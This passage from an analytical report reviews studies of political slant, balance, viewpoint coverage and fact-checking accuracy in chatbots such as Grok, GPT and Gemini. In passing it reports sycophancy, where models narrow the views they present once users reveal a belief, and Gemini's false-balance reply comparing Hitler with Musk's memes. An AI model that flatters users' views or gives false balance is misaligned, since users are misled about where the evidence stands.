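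In theory, the frontier is a continuous curve, since a writer can always reword an answer to please one side slightly more. It crosses the line of equal approval at one point, which any sensible measure of imbalance would pick. When there are only a few answers to choose from, the choice of measure can matter. Suppose one answer scores 0.70 with conservatives and 0.90 with liberals, while another scores 0.72 and 0.60. The second has the smaller gap, so the rule picks it, although it scores 0.30 lower with liberals and only 0.02 higher with conservatives. A rule that maximised the lower of the two scores would pick the first. Stray and colleagues tried that rule and another based on ratios, and the balanced answers came first equally often under all three.

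### What the experiment found

The ratings form a public dataset called PARETO, which covers 7,434 Americans. The researchers chose 20 issues that divide the public and used ten prompts for each, almost all taken from posts on Reddit, a discussion site. The prompts ranged from neutral questions to strongly worded ones on either side. Each prompt had eight answers of about 150 words or fewer, for a total of 1,600. Each participant stated a position on four issues, read one answer on each without knowing which model wrote it, and rated it.

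At least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides on every issue. When the rule was applied to each issue separately, the balanced answers came first on 12 of the 20 issues, GPT's and Gemini's default answers on three each, and Claude's on two. On average, the default answers of every model except Grok were clearly more popular with liberals. But most of the default answers did better with conservatives on school vouchers and on legal protection for hate speech.

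People gave the highest ratings to answers that argued for their own side, but they rated balanced answers only about 8 per cent lower. The average fell from 0.74 to 0.68 among conservatives and from 0.75 to 0.69 among liberals. Ratings of fairness fell by no more than 2 per cent.

There were large exceptions. Balance lowered approval by 26 per cent among conservatives on abortion, and by 14 per cent among liberals on moving police funds to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these losses to people who object to any mention of the other side's case. This is plausible for abortion, since someone who believes that it kills a child would object to a respectful paragraph in its favour, however it was worded.

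Affirmative action and diversity programmes were both among the 20 issues, so on each some kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. Grok's default answers on affirmative action leaned liberal. But these results are hard to apply to university admissions. The researchers divided people by whether they generally favoured "affirmative action programs for women and minorities", so someone who supports recruiting more women but opposes racial preferences at Harvard had to pick one side. Their question about diversity, equity and inclusion covered only the workplace.

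One of the prompts was "Why isn't affirmative action racist?" Like the question of whether affirmative action is discrimination, this depends partly on the meaning of a word that implies blame. A balanced answer seems to suit such a prompt well because it can explain both meanings and let the user choose.

The balanced answers had an advantage in this contest because the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the two one-sided answers and asked it to condense them fairly, while the models writing default answers received only the question and brief instructions on length and formatting. There were also only eight entrants, and the researchers didn't ask any model to begin with the relevant evidence and then explain what each side makes of it, so nobody knows how such an answer would score. The rule is meant to pick one answer to one question, but each answer got only about 19 ratings, divided between two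 sides, so the averages over ten prompts are more reliable than any comparison of single answers.

### Perceived slant and coverage

Earlier researchers asked people which party an answer favours. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford University put 30 political questions to 24 models and had Americans compare the answers in pairs without knowing which models had written them. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people. Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in models from seven.

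When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, people saw less slant and trusted the answers more. Hall adds in *AI's Political Architecture* that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers they saw as unslanted. This fits the PARETO data, in which balance involved little trade-off. The two projects' findings differ on Grok, which people in Hall's late-summer 2025 results saw as the most left-leaning major model. The projects tested different versions and asked different questions, so both results may be right.

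An answer can have no slant and still be useless. A model that refuses to discuss the death penalty favours neither party, but few people on either side would approve, so its answer would probably fall well short of the frontier. Westwood, Hall and Grimmer also measured slant between the two parties, while Stray and colleagues divided people by their position on each issue. The difference matters because most participants in the PARETO study held a mix of liberal and conservative positions on the four issues they saw.

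Another approach is to count the viewpoints that an answer covers. The Overton window is the range of opinions that people in a society treat as acceptable. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls a set of answers Overton-pluralistic if it contains every potentially reasonable answer in that window. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, made this measurable:

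$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of viewpoints whose holders feel represented}}{\text{number of viewpoints in the window}}$$

The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each of them three questions from a pool of 60. Participants wrote down their own views, voted on other people's statements and rated how well answers from eight models represented them. They then grouped participants who voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5.

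They found six viewpoints on gun control. Suppose an answer covered only the call for stricter laws, which about 61 per cent of participants supported, and a mixed position that about 5 per cent held. It would score 2/6, or 0.33. If each viewpoint counted in proportion to its support, the same answer would score about 0.66. A developer has to decide whether an answer should represent viewpoints equally or according to how many people hold them.

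The eight models, which are now out of date, had average coverage of 0.35 to 0.41, and their answers together covered only 0.69 of the window. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared coverage with the earlier slant ratings for seven of the models. The models that people saw as more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints, but the correlation of −0.41 could easily arise by chance with so few models. Still, OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest coverage on the shared questions and ranked as the second most slanted, so a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

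Adding to an answer never lowers its coverage score. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model can appear more pluralistic just by generating more views, including unsupported ones. Poole-Dayan and colleagues exclude invented views by counting only those that participants hold, but their score still doesn't penalize length. Approval ratings do, since people may dislike a long answer or resent the space it gives their opponents.

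*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) reports that models cover fewer views once users reveal a belief. This is a form of sycophancy, so scores from neutrally worded questions may overstate the range of views that such users see. The PARETO prompts are better in this respect because many take a side. Default answers to these charged prompts got lower approval than answers to neutral ones.

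### Whether any answer can be neutral

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no system can avoid favouring some political views over others. Neutrality, they say, rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which some people rank below other values. Even silence helps whichever side is already stronger. Nobody could confirm that an answer was neutral, since its effects are uncertain and its maker's intentions are hidden. A model could also be neutral on average and still give a particular user a slanted answer, because it picks its words partly at random.

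Most of these arguments don't apply to maximum equal approval, because it measures how people rate an answer and doesn't require the answer to be politically neutral. But the argument about tolerance does apply, because the rule suits people who like to hear both sides much better than it suits an opponent of abortion who objects to hearing the other side.

A related objection is that equal treatment of a strong group and a weak one preserves the strong group's advantage. Stray and colleagues reply that their rule gives a small group's approval as much weight as a large group's. They add that openly favouring the weaker side would drive the other side to a different source, and that people often disagree about which side is weaker.

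Since full neutrality cannot be achieved, Fisher and colleagues describe eight ways to approximate it. A model can refuse to answer, which is safe but unhelpful, or it can say something related, such as stating the ages that schools serve when asked what share of a budget should go to them. It can present all reasonable views, or take a side and label the answer as biased. It can treat every user alike, or adopt each user's own leanings, which gives people what they want but may entrench their opinions. Its developer can publish a description of its biases, like a nutrition label. Users can also choose among many models with different leanings, so that the market is more balanced than any one model.

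The balanced answers in the PARETO study are a two-sided version of presenting all reasonable views. Fisher and colleagues warn that this approach makes answers long and leaves people arguing over what counts as reasonable. It also risks false balance, giving a less credible view the same standing as a more credible one.

### False balance

Deciding when balance is false means deciding which questions are open. For a test of several models, Fisher and colleagues turned articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into opinion questions and decided that models should answer them directly. GPT-4o did so 64.6 per cent of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several views in 68.8 per cent of cases and avoided the question in another 16.7 per cent. The researchers treated human rights as settled and most other political opinions as open, choices they describe as subjective. The models are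 long out of date, but testers still have to make such choices. Hand's epistemic test requires the same kind of judgement, which a survey of what people approve of can't replace.

Hall gives a starker example in *AI’s Political Architecture*. In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and Gemini replied that it was up to each individual to decide. Google quickly fixed the problem.

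Some participants in the PARETO study saw false balance in answers to ordinary policy questions too. One wrote about school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin". Such complaints were rare, at about 4 for every 1,000 balanced answers. Participants strongly disliked about 4 per cent of the balanced answers, compared with 14 per cent of the one-sided ones, and a tenth of their comments on the balanced answers they strongly disliked mentioned false balance.

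But the number of complaints doesn't show how often the answers gave false balance. The person who objected to hearing the case for vouchers may have thought the evidence was lopsided, or may simply have opposed vouchers, and the approval score would be low either way. Readers who don't know the evidence can't tell when an answer misrepresents it. People also see bias where there is little. Of the comments on strongly disliked balanced answers, 45 per cent called them one-sided or unbalanced, although each side had a paragraph of the same length.

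### Approval without accuracy

The formula contains no term for truth, so a false answer can score well if both sides approve of it. One example is the claim that Black and Hispanic enrolment fell across American universities after the Supreme Court's ruling, which is wrong for four-year universities as a whole. A defender of affirmative action might welcome the claim as proof that the ruling did harm, while a critic might see it as proof of how heavily universities had relied on race.

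The rule can also penalize an answer for including a true statement. Suppose an answer about California's ban includes the finding that Hispanic applicants' wages fell, and scores 0.62 with critics of affirmative action and 0.76 with defenders. Another answer omits the finding and scores 0.68 and 0.69. Both are on the frontier, but the second has the smaller gap, so the rule picks the less informative answer.

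Stray and colleagues hope for the opposite result. They hypothesize that people will mark down misleading arguments from the other side, so an answer will have to be accurate to keep everyone's approval. They cite research in which partisan motives helped people check facts. Community Notes, the correction system on X, also relies on agreement between raters who usually disagree. The hypothesis is reasonable when a falsehood helps one side and the other side knows enough to spot it, but much weaker when both sides like the falsehood or neither knows the facts.

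The researchers leave the hypothesis for future work, but the comments in their data give some reason for doubt. Among people who liked the answer they read, 24 per cent of comments on default answers praised accuracy or reliability, compared with 13 per cent for balanced answers. Far more comments on balanced answers praised their respectful tone or even-handedness. These are impressions, so they don't show that the balanced answers contained more errors, but they suggest that people approved of those answers mainly for reasons other than accuracy.

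Stray and colleagues limit their claim to questions of value. They would apply the rule to whether someone favours a carbon tax, but not to whether the climate is changing. Yet some of their own prompts have factual answers. One is whether an unskilled person would get the same pay as a trained worker under a universal basic income. The answer is no, because the scheme in the study would give every adult about $1,000 a month whether or not they work, and a trained worker would receive that on top of a wage. Another is how a $15 minimum wage would benefit anyone, which is largely a question about its effects. The researchers also argue that most disputes mix facts with values. If so, a rule limited to questions of value will cover few of the questions people ask.

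For mixed questions, a developer could first discard any answer with factual errors or serious omissions, then use approval from both sides to choose among the rest. On affirmative action, every remaining answer would report the enrolment figures and the wage findings correctly, and the developer would use approval to choose how to present the dispute over whether groups have moral claims. This seems better than using accuracy or approval alone, but someone would still have to decide what counts as an error or a serious omission.

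Someone also has to decide which positions count as sides. Stray and colleagues suggest deciding by group size. If an answer has room for $k$ positions and the population is $n$, any like-minded group of at least $n/k$ people would get proportional representation. With room for four positions, a quarter of the population would be enough, however weak its arguments. This is close to the disagreement test that Hand rejected, and it has the same weakness when the facts are settled. Stray and colleagues reply that a faction shut out of democratic debate is likely to attack democracy itself, although they would make exceptions for cases such as incitement to imminent violence. This is a good reason for a chatbot to describe what such a group believes, but it can still tell the user that the belief is false.

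## The view that no chatbot answer is a neutral record of the truth

A chatbot that tells users a belief is false helps them only if its answers are a good guide to the truth. Some critics think the way people build chatbots makes this impossible on contested questions, however carefully a developer weighs the evidence or balances the sides.

Three American campaign groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), made this case in a July 2026 legal comment. They were responding to a proposal by the US consumer protection agency, the FTC (2026), that a company could be deceiving consumers if it distorted a chatbot's answers for undisclosed ideological ends. The groups also object on free speech grounds, but their technical argument doesn't depend on that objection.

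### No unaltered baseline

The FTC's announcement refers to a presidential order about state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models". That wording suggests that a model gives truthful answers until somebody interferes with it. Fisher and colleagues deny that any system can be politically neutral, while the three groups argue that a model has no original truthful state to interfere with.

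Training rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, whether or not it is true. The groups draw on Resnik's *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2025) to point out that a model is accurate in the strict technical sense when its probabilities match those of the language it learned from, which is not the same as being right about the world.

Models trained only on old texts make the difference easy to see. *TimeCapsule* (2026) describes a model trained only on texts from 1800 to 1875, which preserves that period's prejudices about empire and gender. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) reports much the same about a model trained on pre-modern Chinese works. By the technical measure, this is a success. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) assigned 240 people to either GPT-5.5 or Talkie, a model trained only on English text published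 before 1930. Participants had to predict whether their model would call morally disputed situations good, bad or neither. Compared with the GPT-5.5 group, the Talkie group became less inclined to think that people used to be more moral. A current chatbot also learns from particular writers at a particular time, but its readers live in that time and are less likely to notice.

After this first stage of training, a model isn't much use and may not even stop once it has answered, so developers can't skip post-training or the choices it involves. The groups conclude that a model isn't purely factual at any stage, so a regulator can't tell a company to return to a purely factual version. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), an article by the law firm ZwillGen, makes the same argument and adds that every developer must decide how sure a model has to be before it answers. A model that is unsure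 of a date, for example, can guess or admit that it doesn't know. A lower threshold produces more answers and more mistakes.

A model already has political leanings before post-training, so that earlier version can't serve as a neutral baseline. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training documents of three open models and used other models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In the data for the earlier training stages, about 5 per cent of documents leaned left or right, and left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one. The post-training data contained less political material, but the ratio was between 4.5 and 6.3 to one. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated with the models' own at 0.88, and most of the models already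 showed a correlation before post-training.

A correlation doesn't prove that the documents caused the stances. An equal number of left-leaning and right-leaning documents also wouldn't be a record of the truth, just as a centrist answer isn't necessarily correct.

### Bias as part of the design

Resnik, of the University of Maryland, goes further and argues that harmful bias follows from what a language model is. He gives three statements about American nurses: they are healthcare workers, they are likely to wear blue at work, and they are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is true by definition. The second happens to be true, and using it to guess who is a nurse does no harm. The third also happens to be true, but it would be wrong to assume at a party that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit.

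Language models learn patterns in text regardless of what causes them. The word "nurse" occurs more often near "hospital" than near "theater" because of what it means. It also occurs more often near "she" than near "he" because most nurses are women. According to Resnik, the statistics don't distinguish between these kinds of pattern. In the same way, a model trained on decades of argument about affirmative action will learn to associate the policy with both "justice" and "unqualified", whether or not either association is fair.

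His definition of harmful bias shows what is missing. Let $a$ be the information a system has about a case, $a^*$ the same information without anything it would be wrong to use, and $o$ the output. Harmful bias is then the distance $D$ between two sets of probabilities, which is zero when they are identical:

$$B = D\big(P(o \mid a) \,\|\, P(o \mid a^*)\big)$$

If removing the dress from a description leaves the system's guess unchanged, $B$ is zero. Resnik prints the reciprocal of this distance, presumably by mistake, since that would give this unbiased system an infinite $B$. Anyone using the formula has to decide what to leave out of $a^*$, which is a moral judgement. A turnabout test involves a similar judgement, since the tester decides that the political label shouldn't count.

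Post-training adds such judgements, but Resnik thinks it only replaces the biases of a huge number of writers with those of a few raters and the developers who instruct them. It also can't change the model very much, because developers usually penalise the model for straying too far from its earlier state. Without that penalty, it may learn to produce gibberish that scores well. Resnik cites a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which models described African Americans favourably when asked directly but still showed prejudice against people who wrote in African American dialect.

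Resnik admits that he has no proof that models fail to learn the distinctions he cares about. People also write about which assumptions are unfair, so the training text contains evidence about norms as well as stereotypes. He replies that a model may describe a norm correctly without following it, and the dialect study supports him, at least for the models of its time. He also says his conclusion could change for models trained on carefully selected text, or on evidence other than text.

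But a biased statement can still be true. The statement about nurses and dresses is true, and Resnik objects to how someone might use it. His argument is a reason to watch how a model draws conclusions about people, but it doesn't show that the model's statements are wrong.

### Ambiguity collapse

A yes or no answer to "Was affirmative action discrimination?" depends on which meaning of "discrimination" the model used, and the user never sees that choice. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model settles on one of a term's several legitimate interpretations, bypassing the discussion through which people normally work out what the term should mean. The paper leaves aside words such as "bank", where the context makes one sense clearly correct.

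Their example from the courts is an American insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning. It answered that the installation could be considered landscaping, though differently worded prompts produced the opposite answer. "Landscaping" might mean making land look attractive, maintaining what grows there, or altering the environment generally. A judge would ordinarily compare these meanings and publish reasons for choosing one, which later courts could criticise, whereas ChatGPT's reply read like a statement of fact about English.

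Gur-Arieh and colleagues sort the risks by whether they arise in the process of working out a meaning, in the output a user receives, or in the ecosystem, which is the language and habits of a whole society.

| Level | Risk | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Deliberative closure | People stop weighing the possible meanings themselves |
| Process | Pedagogical erosion | Learners lose practice in reasoning |
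| Process | Displacement of interpretive authority | The power to settle a meaning passes from accountable people to developers |
| Output | Epistemic narrowing | Other meanings and borderline cases drop out of sight |
| Output | Normative smuggling | The model's value judgement replaces the user's and looks like a neutral fact |
| Ecosystem | Interpretive lock-in | An early interpretation becomes the default |
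| Ecosystem | Monoculture | Different models all settle on the same meaning |
| Ecosystem | Breakdown of shared meaning | Groups receive different meanings, or a model pins down a vague term that had held a coalition together |
| Ecosystem | Diminished tolerance for ambiguity | People become worse at leaving a question open |

They find four of these in the trampoline case: deliberative closure, displacement of authority, narrowing and normative smuggling.

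People settle meanings too, and a newspaper columnist may do it with less care than a chatbot. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that a few systems answer a vast number of questions, that users tend to take a polished reply as final, and that there is no identifiable author to appeal to. This is plausible, but their paper is theoretical. It collects examples and doesn't measure how often any of the nine harms occurs. They also accept that a model often has to pick one meaning to be useful.

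Models can agree on an answer that isn't neutral. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite research in which models told to give "unbiased" answers consistently ignored differences between groups, although some conceptions of fairness require taking those differences into account. That interpretation of "unbiased" is much closer to the position of affirmative action's critics than to that of its defenders.

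Developers can address ambiguity collapse by having a model list the main interpretations or ask which one the user means. One proposed moderation system checks each case against several rewordings of the same policy and sends it to a person when the verdicts differ. Ambiguity collapse is therefore a fault in particular answers that a model can avoid, though someone still has to decide which meanings to mention.

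### Answers that change with the language

Who has the better claim to an island doesn't depend on the language of the question. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 disputed issues and collected 3,117 answers. Another model labelled which side each answer took, and people who checked 60 of these labels found 58 correct.

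Seven of the issues involved countries with different languages, and the researchers asked seven models about these in both languages. The model changed sides between languages in 18 of the 49 combinations of model and issue (36.7 per cent). For instance, GPT-4o-mini favoured Greece in the dispute over the Aegean islands when the question was in Greek, and Turkey when it was in Turkish. Models tended to support the side whose language the researchers used. Alali and colleagues suggest that Turkish documents more often support Turkey's position and that a Turkish question makes the model rely on them more, but they didn't test this explanation.

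In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, nothing the researchers tried changed the model's position, including rewording the questions and adding arguments for one side or both. None of the seven models changed sides between Russian and Ukrainian when asked who was justified in the war that began in 2022.

However, a consistent answer isn't necessarily true. GPT-5 rejected China's position on the South China Sea under every method, while DeepSeek, a Chinese model, supported it under every method, so at most one of them can be right. The study's design may also have exaggerated the reversals, because many questions required the model to choose between two named countries. In an ordinary conversation, it could have said that both had valid arguments.

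*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras et al., 2026) avoided forced choices by asking models for whole passages. The study covered 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics, including immigration, gender and democracy. For each combination, the model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones, about 74,000 in all. Software converted each passage into numbers that represent its content, and a statistical classifier learned to separate the model's arguments for the position from its arguments against it. The classifier then scored each neutral passage between −1 and +1. The researchers call the average score the neutral point.

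The prompting language accounted for 62 per cent of the systematic variation in the answers, the topic for 26 per cent and the choice of model for 12 per cent. The effect of a language depended on the topic, so few languages produced answers that leaned the same way on everything. These patterns were similar across models, and the average pattern of any ten predicted that of the eleventh with a mean correlation of 0.61. A user who distrusts an answer therefore can't correct for the effect of language just by trying another company's chatbot.

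Systematic variation made up only 12 per cent of the total, however, and language accounted for 62 per cent of that, so language explains a little over 7 per cent of the whole (0.62 × 0.12 ≈ 0.074). The other 88 per cent was variation between passages that the same model wrote in the same language on the same topic. It hardly changed when the researchers removed the random element from the models' choice of words, and they attribute it to the wording of the prompts. Some of this variation is reasonable, since one prompt might ask for a news article about the economics of immigration and another for an editorial on a different aspect.

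Translation may explain part of the language effect, though probably not all of it. The experiment used only one set of translations, which another model produced, and swapping near-synonyms within a language moved the neutral point by 0.163, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model. The scale can also shift between languages. If a model argues against immigration more mildly in Thai than in English, its neutral point may move even when its neutral passages say the same thing in both. The experiment therefore shows that models are inconsistent in how they place themselves between two sides, but it doesn't show that Thai readers get different facts.

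The Qatar study is more troubling because GPT-4o-mini backed Greece when asked in Greek and Turkey when asked in Turkish, so its answer depended on something other than the merits of the dispute.

### Whether choices rule out truth

A chatbot's answer can still be true even though people made many choices in building the system that produced it. The editors of an encyclopedia choose what to include, but a reader can still check whether an entry has the right date. Likewise, a chatbot's statement about Harvard's enrolment is true if it matches the university's records.

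The three groups agree that individual facts in an answer can be accurate or inaccurate, and that accuracy is a clear idea for a system that makes medical diagnoses, where testers know the correct labels. But they reject applying it to a language model's behaviour as a whole, since nobody can say whether a search engine's algorithm is "accurate" either. They also object to treating a chatbot like a measuring instrument, and they are right that a thermometer measures one quantity while a chatbot takes any question. Testers can still assemble questions with known answers and count the mistakes, though the score applies only to that kind of question and not to truthfulness in general.

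This limits what the no-baseline argument can prove. Suppose a company changed its model so that it no longer reported the fall in Black enrolment at Harvard. A tester could show that the new version was less accurate by comparing both versions with the university's figures, even if the old one was not natural or neutral. The argument does refute the idea that removing developers' choices would leave only the truth. ZwillGen gives an example of developers' choices making systems more accurate. Early facial recognition systems learned mostly from white men's faces and made more mistakes with everyone else, until developers chose better training images.

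A model that learns patterns in language can also pick up many truths about the world, since people often write that something happened because it did. *AI Shouldn't Decide What's True* (Bailey and Schneider, 2023) argues that knowledge requires a transparent justification, while a chatbot offers a few paragraphs with no explanation of where they came from. Chatbots that search the web partly answer this objection because they can link to their sources. Nobody can find a justification in a model's billions of internal numbers, but a reader can open the page with Harvard's figures, and is still taking the answer on trust without doing so.

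Answers about concepts and values are harder to check because there is no comparable record to consult. A critic can ask which meaning of a disputed word a model used, or look for inconsistency in its principles, but even moral realists have no agreed way to find out whether its answer about fairness is true. The critics' case is strongest here because the developer's choices can determine such an answer with no outside record to correct them.

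Supporters of this view have a good case against treating a model as an authority on factual matters that nobody needs to check. One simple check is to repeat a question in another language. If someone asks about the Aegean islands in Turkish and then in Greek, and the answers differ, they have good reason to read the treaties.

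## How accurate chatbots are on political claims that can be checked

Asking a chatbot about the Aegean islands in two languages can show that it is inconsistent, but not how often it is right. Measuring accuracy requires an answer key. For political claims, testers have taken the answers from professional fact-checkers, academics, parties, election offices and advocacy groups, or have waited to see what happened. A chatbot's score depends partly on which source they used.

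### PolitiFact's verdicts

Journalists at PolitiFact, an American organisation, rate political claims on a six-label scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". For *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2026), DeVerna, Yang and colleagues gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated over 18 years and asked them to predict each claim's label.

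The researchers scored the models with a measure called macro F1. For each label, precision ($P$) is the share of the model's uses of that label that were correct, and recall ($R$) is the share of the claims with that label that the model found. The two combine into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro F1 is the average of this number over the six labels. A perfect model scores 1, while random guessing scores at most about 0.17.

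Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that models scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3 when they answered from memory, so some did no better than guessing. Letting them reason for longer added only 0.06 on average. Web search moderately improved the scores of OpenAI's models but did little for Google's, which rarely found relevant pages. The researchers then built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's own articles and gave the models the most relevant ones with each claim. The best score was 0.90 with these summaries, compared with 0.27 without them.

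DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models mainly lack the right information, not the ability to reason about it. This goes a little too far. A summary of a PolitiFact article usually reveals the verdict, so the model mostly had to read and repeat it. That would be useful in a fact-checking service, but it is weak evidence of how a chatbot would handle a claim that nobody has checked yet.

The low scores also understate the models' accuracy, because a model that answers "Half True" when PolitiFact said "Mostly True" gets no more credit than one that answers "Pants on Fire". The claim that Black and Hispanic enrolment fell after the Supreme Court's ruling, for example, is roughly right for the most selective colleges but wrong for four-year universities as a whole. Two careful journalists could give it different labels, depending on how much weight they put on the missing distinction.

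Models do better when they only have to reject a falsehood. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026), the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote queries based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, although the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. But the British fact-checkers at Full Fact (2026) found several models repeating false claims that were circulating online, both before and after Full Fact had published corrections, which help only if a model finds and relies on them.

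Even a model that finds good sources may not satisfy both sides. The models with web search cited PolitiFact most often, followed by outlets such as the Associated Press and CNN. NewsGuard rated nearly 99 per cent of the sources as generally credible, but overall they leaned left, even when PolitiFact was excluded. The researchers couldn't tell whether the lean came from the models, their search tools or the supply of news.

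### Fact-checks on X

Users of X can tag a chatbot under a post and ask whether the post is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) studied these requests to Grok and to Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, in *@Grok Is This True?* They revised their figures after the February 2026 version, and Wack and Warren (2026) give the newer ones in *Fact-check?*, including a count of 1,555,275 English-language requests between February and September 2025.

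People who asked Grok leaned Republican, while those who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic. In the February version, users from both parties were more likely to request checks on posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Earlier research with professional fact-checkers and crowds found the same pattern. But because users choose which posts to question, these ratings don't show what share of either party's posts is false.

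To test accuracy, the researchers hired three professional fact-checkers. In the newer version, which covers 188 posts, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 per cent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 per cent of the time. A gap that small on 188 posts could easily be chance. Grok compared less well in the February version, which covered 100 posts. The Grok bot on X matched a fact-checker 54.5 per cent of the time and Perplexity's bot 57.7 per cent, while the fact-checkers matched one another 64.0 per cent of the time. The researchers also tested Grok-4 through its developer interface, and it matched the fact-checkers 64 per cent of the time, as Rand reported when announcing the paper. Part of the change between versions may come from which form of Grok the researchers counted.

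The researchers also ran a preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans, reported in the February version. Reading a bot's fact-check moved people's beliefs towards its verdict, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to fact-checks when they knew these came from Grok, but naming Perplexity didn't produce this split. Trust in Grok also differed by party. This is a problem for using chatbots as referees, because accuracy alone won't make both sides accept the same one. A persuasive fact-check can also give people false beliefs when its verdict is wrong.

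Tests based on published fact-checks contain a different mix of true and false claims from the claims people ask chatbots about. Wack and Warren cite earlier research in which only 11 per cent of PolitiFact's articles reached a verdict of "True" or "Mostly True". In their own sample of requests from January and February 2026, Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4 per cent of them true. A chatbot that is good at spotting false claims but too often rejects true ones would score better on PolitiFact's claims than on those users ask about on X. Only 30.4 per cent of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, so users get little help in checking them.

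### The highest score a perfect source could get

Fact-checkers can't all be right when they disagree, so even a perfect source would sometimes fail to match them. This makes Grok-3's 57.9 per cent less poor than the same mark would be in an exam.

Suppose that every post is either true or false, that each fact-checker is right with probability $p$, and that their mistakes are independent. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

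$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.593$$

This gives a $p$ of about 0.72. A source that never made a mistake would match a fact-checker only when the fact-checker was right, so it would score about 72 per cent. Tossing a coin would score 50 per cent. Grok-3's score therefore belongs on a scale that runs from 50 to 72, not from 0 to 100. If Grok-3 is right with probability $g$, then

$$pg + (1-p)(1-g) = 0.579$$

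and $g$ is about 0.68. On these assumptions, Grok-3 is slightly less accurate than one of the fact-checkers.

The real ratings included options between true and false. In the February version, Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6 per cent of the posts they both rated, and opposite ratings, one true and one false, to 13.6 per cent. On the remaining third, at least one must have chosen an intermediate rating. If there are three possible ratings and mistakes are spread evenly over the two wrong ones, the first equation becomes $p^2 + (1-p)^2/2 = 0.593$. Each fact-checker is then right about 75 per cent of the time and Grok-3 about 73 per cent. The number of possible ratings changes the ceiling by only a few percentage points.

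The assumption that fact-checkers make mistakes independently is harder to defend, because those who rely on the same mistaken news report will make the same error. Shared errors would make them agree more often than their accuracy warrants, so each would be right less than 72 per cent of the time. Grok may rely on that report too, which would inflate its score.

Fact-checkers can also disagree without either having made a mistake. For *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, researchers hired three professionals to check 207 articles and had them discuss their disagreements on the first 20. The disagreements were reasoned, not the result of carelessness or misunderstanding. A post can be literally accurate and still misleading, and people can reasonably differ about which matters more.

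Using the majority verdict of three fact-checkers would raise the ceiling to about 80 per cent in the two-rating case, but it would not help where the dispute is about what a word means. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, which compared PolitiFact, Snopes and FactCheck.org, recommends estimating how reliable fact-checks are. The PolitiFact test of 15 models used only one organisation's verdicts, so it gives no ceiling for its scores, and a perfect source might have scored well below 1.

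### Experts' scores and parties' positions

Fact-checkers usually rate one claim at a time, but experts can judge a whole answer, including what it leaves out. In *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (2026), Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues tested the free versions of eight chatbots in 2025 on 30 topics in 15 countries, such as caste in India and immigration in Britain. One group of experts wrote or verified a reference paragraph on each topic. A second group used the reference paragraphs for orientation and scored the chatbots' paragraphs from 1 to 5 on neutrality, factuality, balance and tone.

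The chatbots were fairly accurate, with average factuality scores ranging from about 3.75 to 4.38 across the countries. Brazil and Egypt had the highest scores, while Mexico, Romania and Colombia were near the bottom. The researchers think chatbots do better on countries with plenty of accessible published material. Stricter scorers in some countries may also explain part of the difference.

The overall scores are less informative about accuracy because they average all four qualities. An answer with 2 for factuality, 5 for neutrality, 4 for balance and 5 for tone would average 4, close to ChatGPT's overall 4.10. Grok ranked first overall with 4.59, which readers could easily misread as meaning that it was the most factually accurate.

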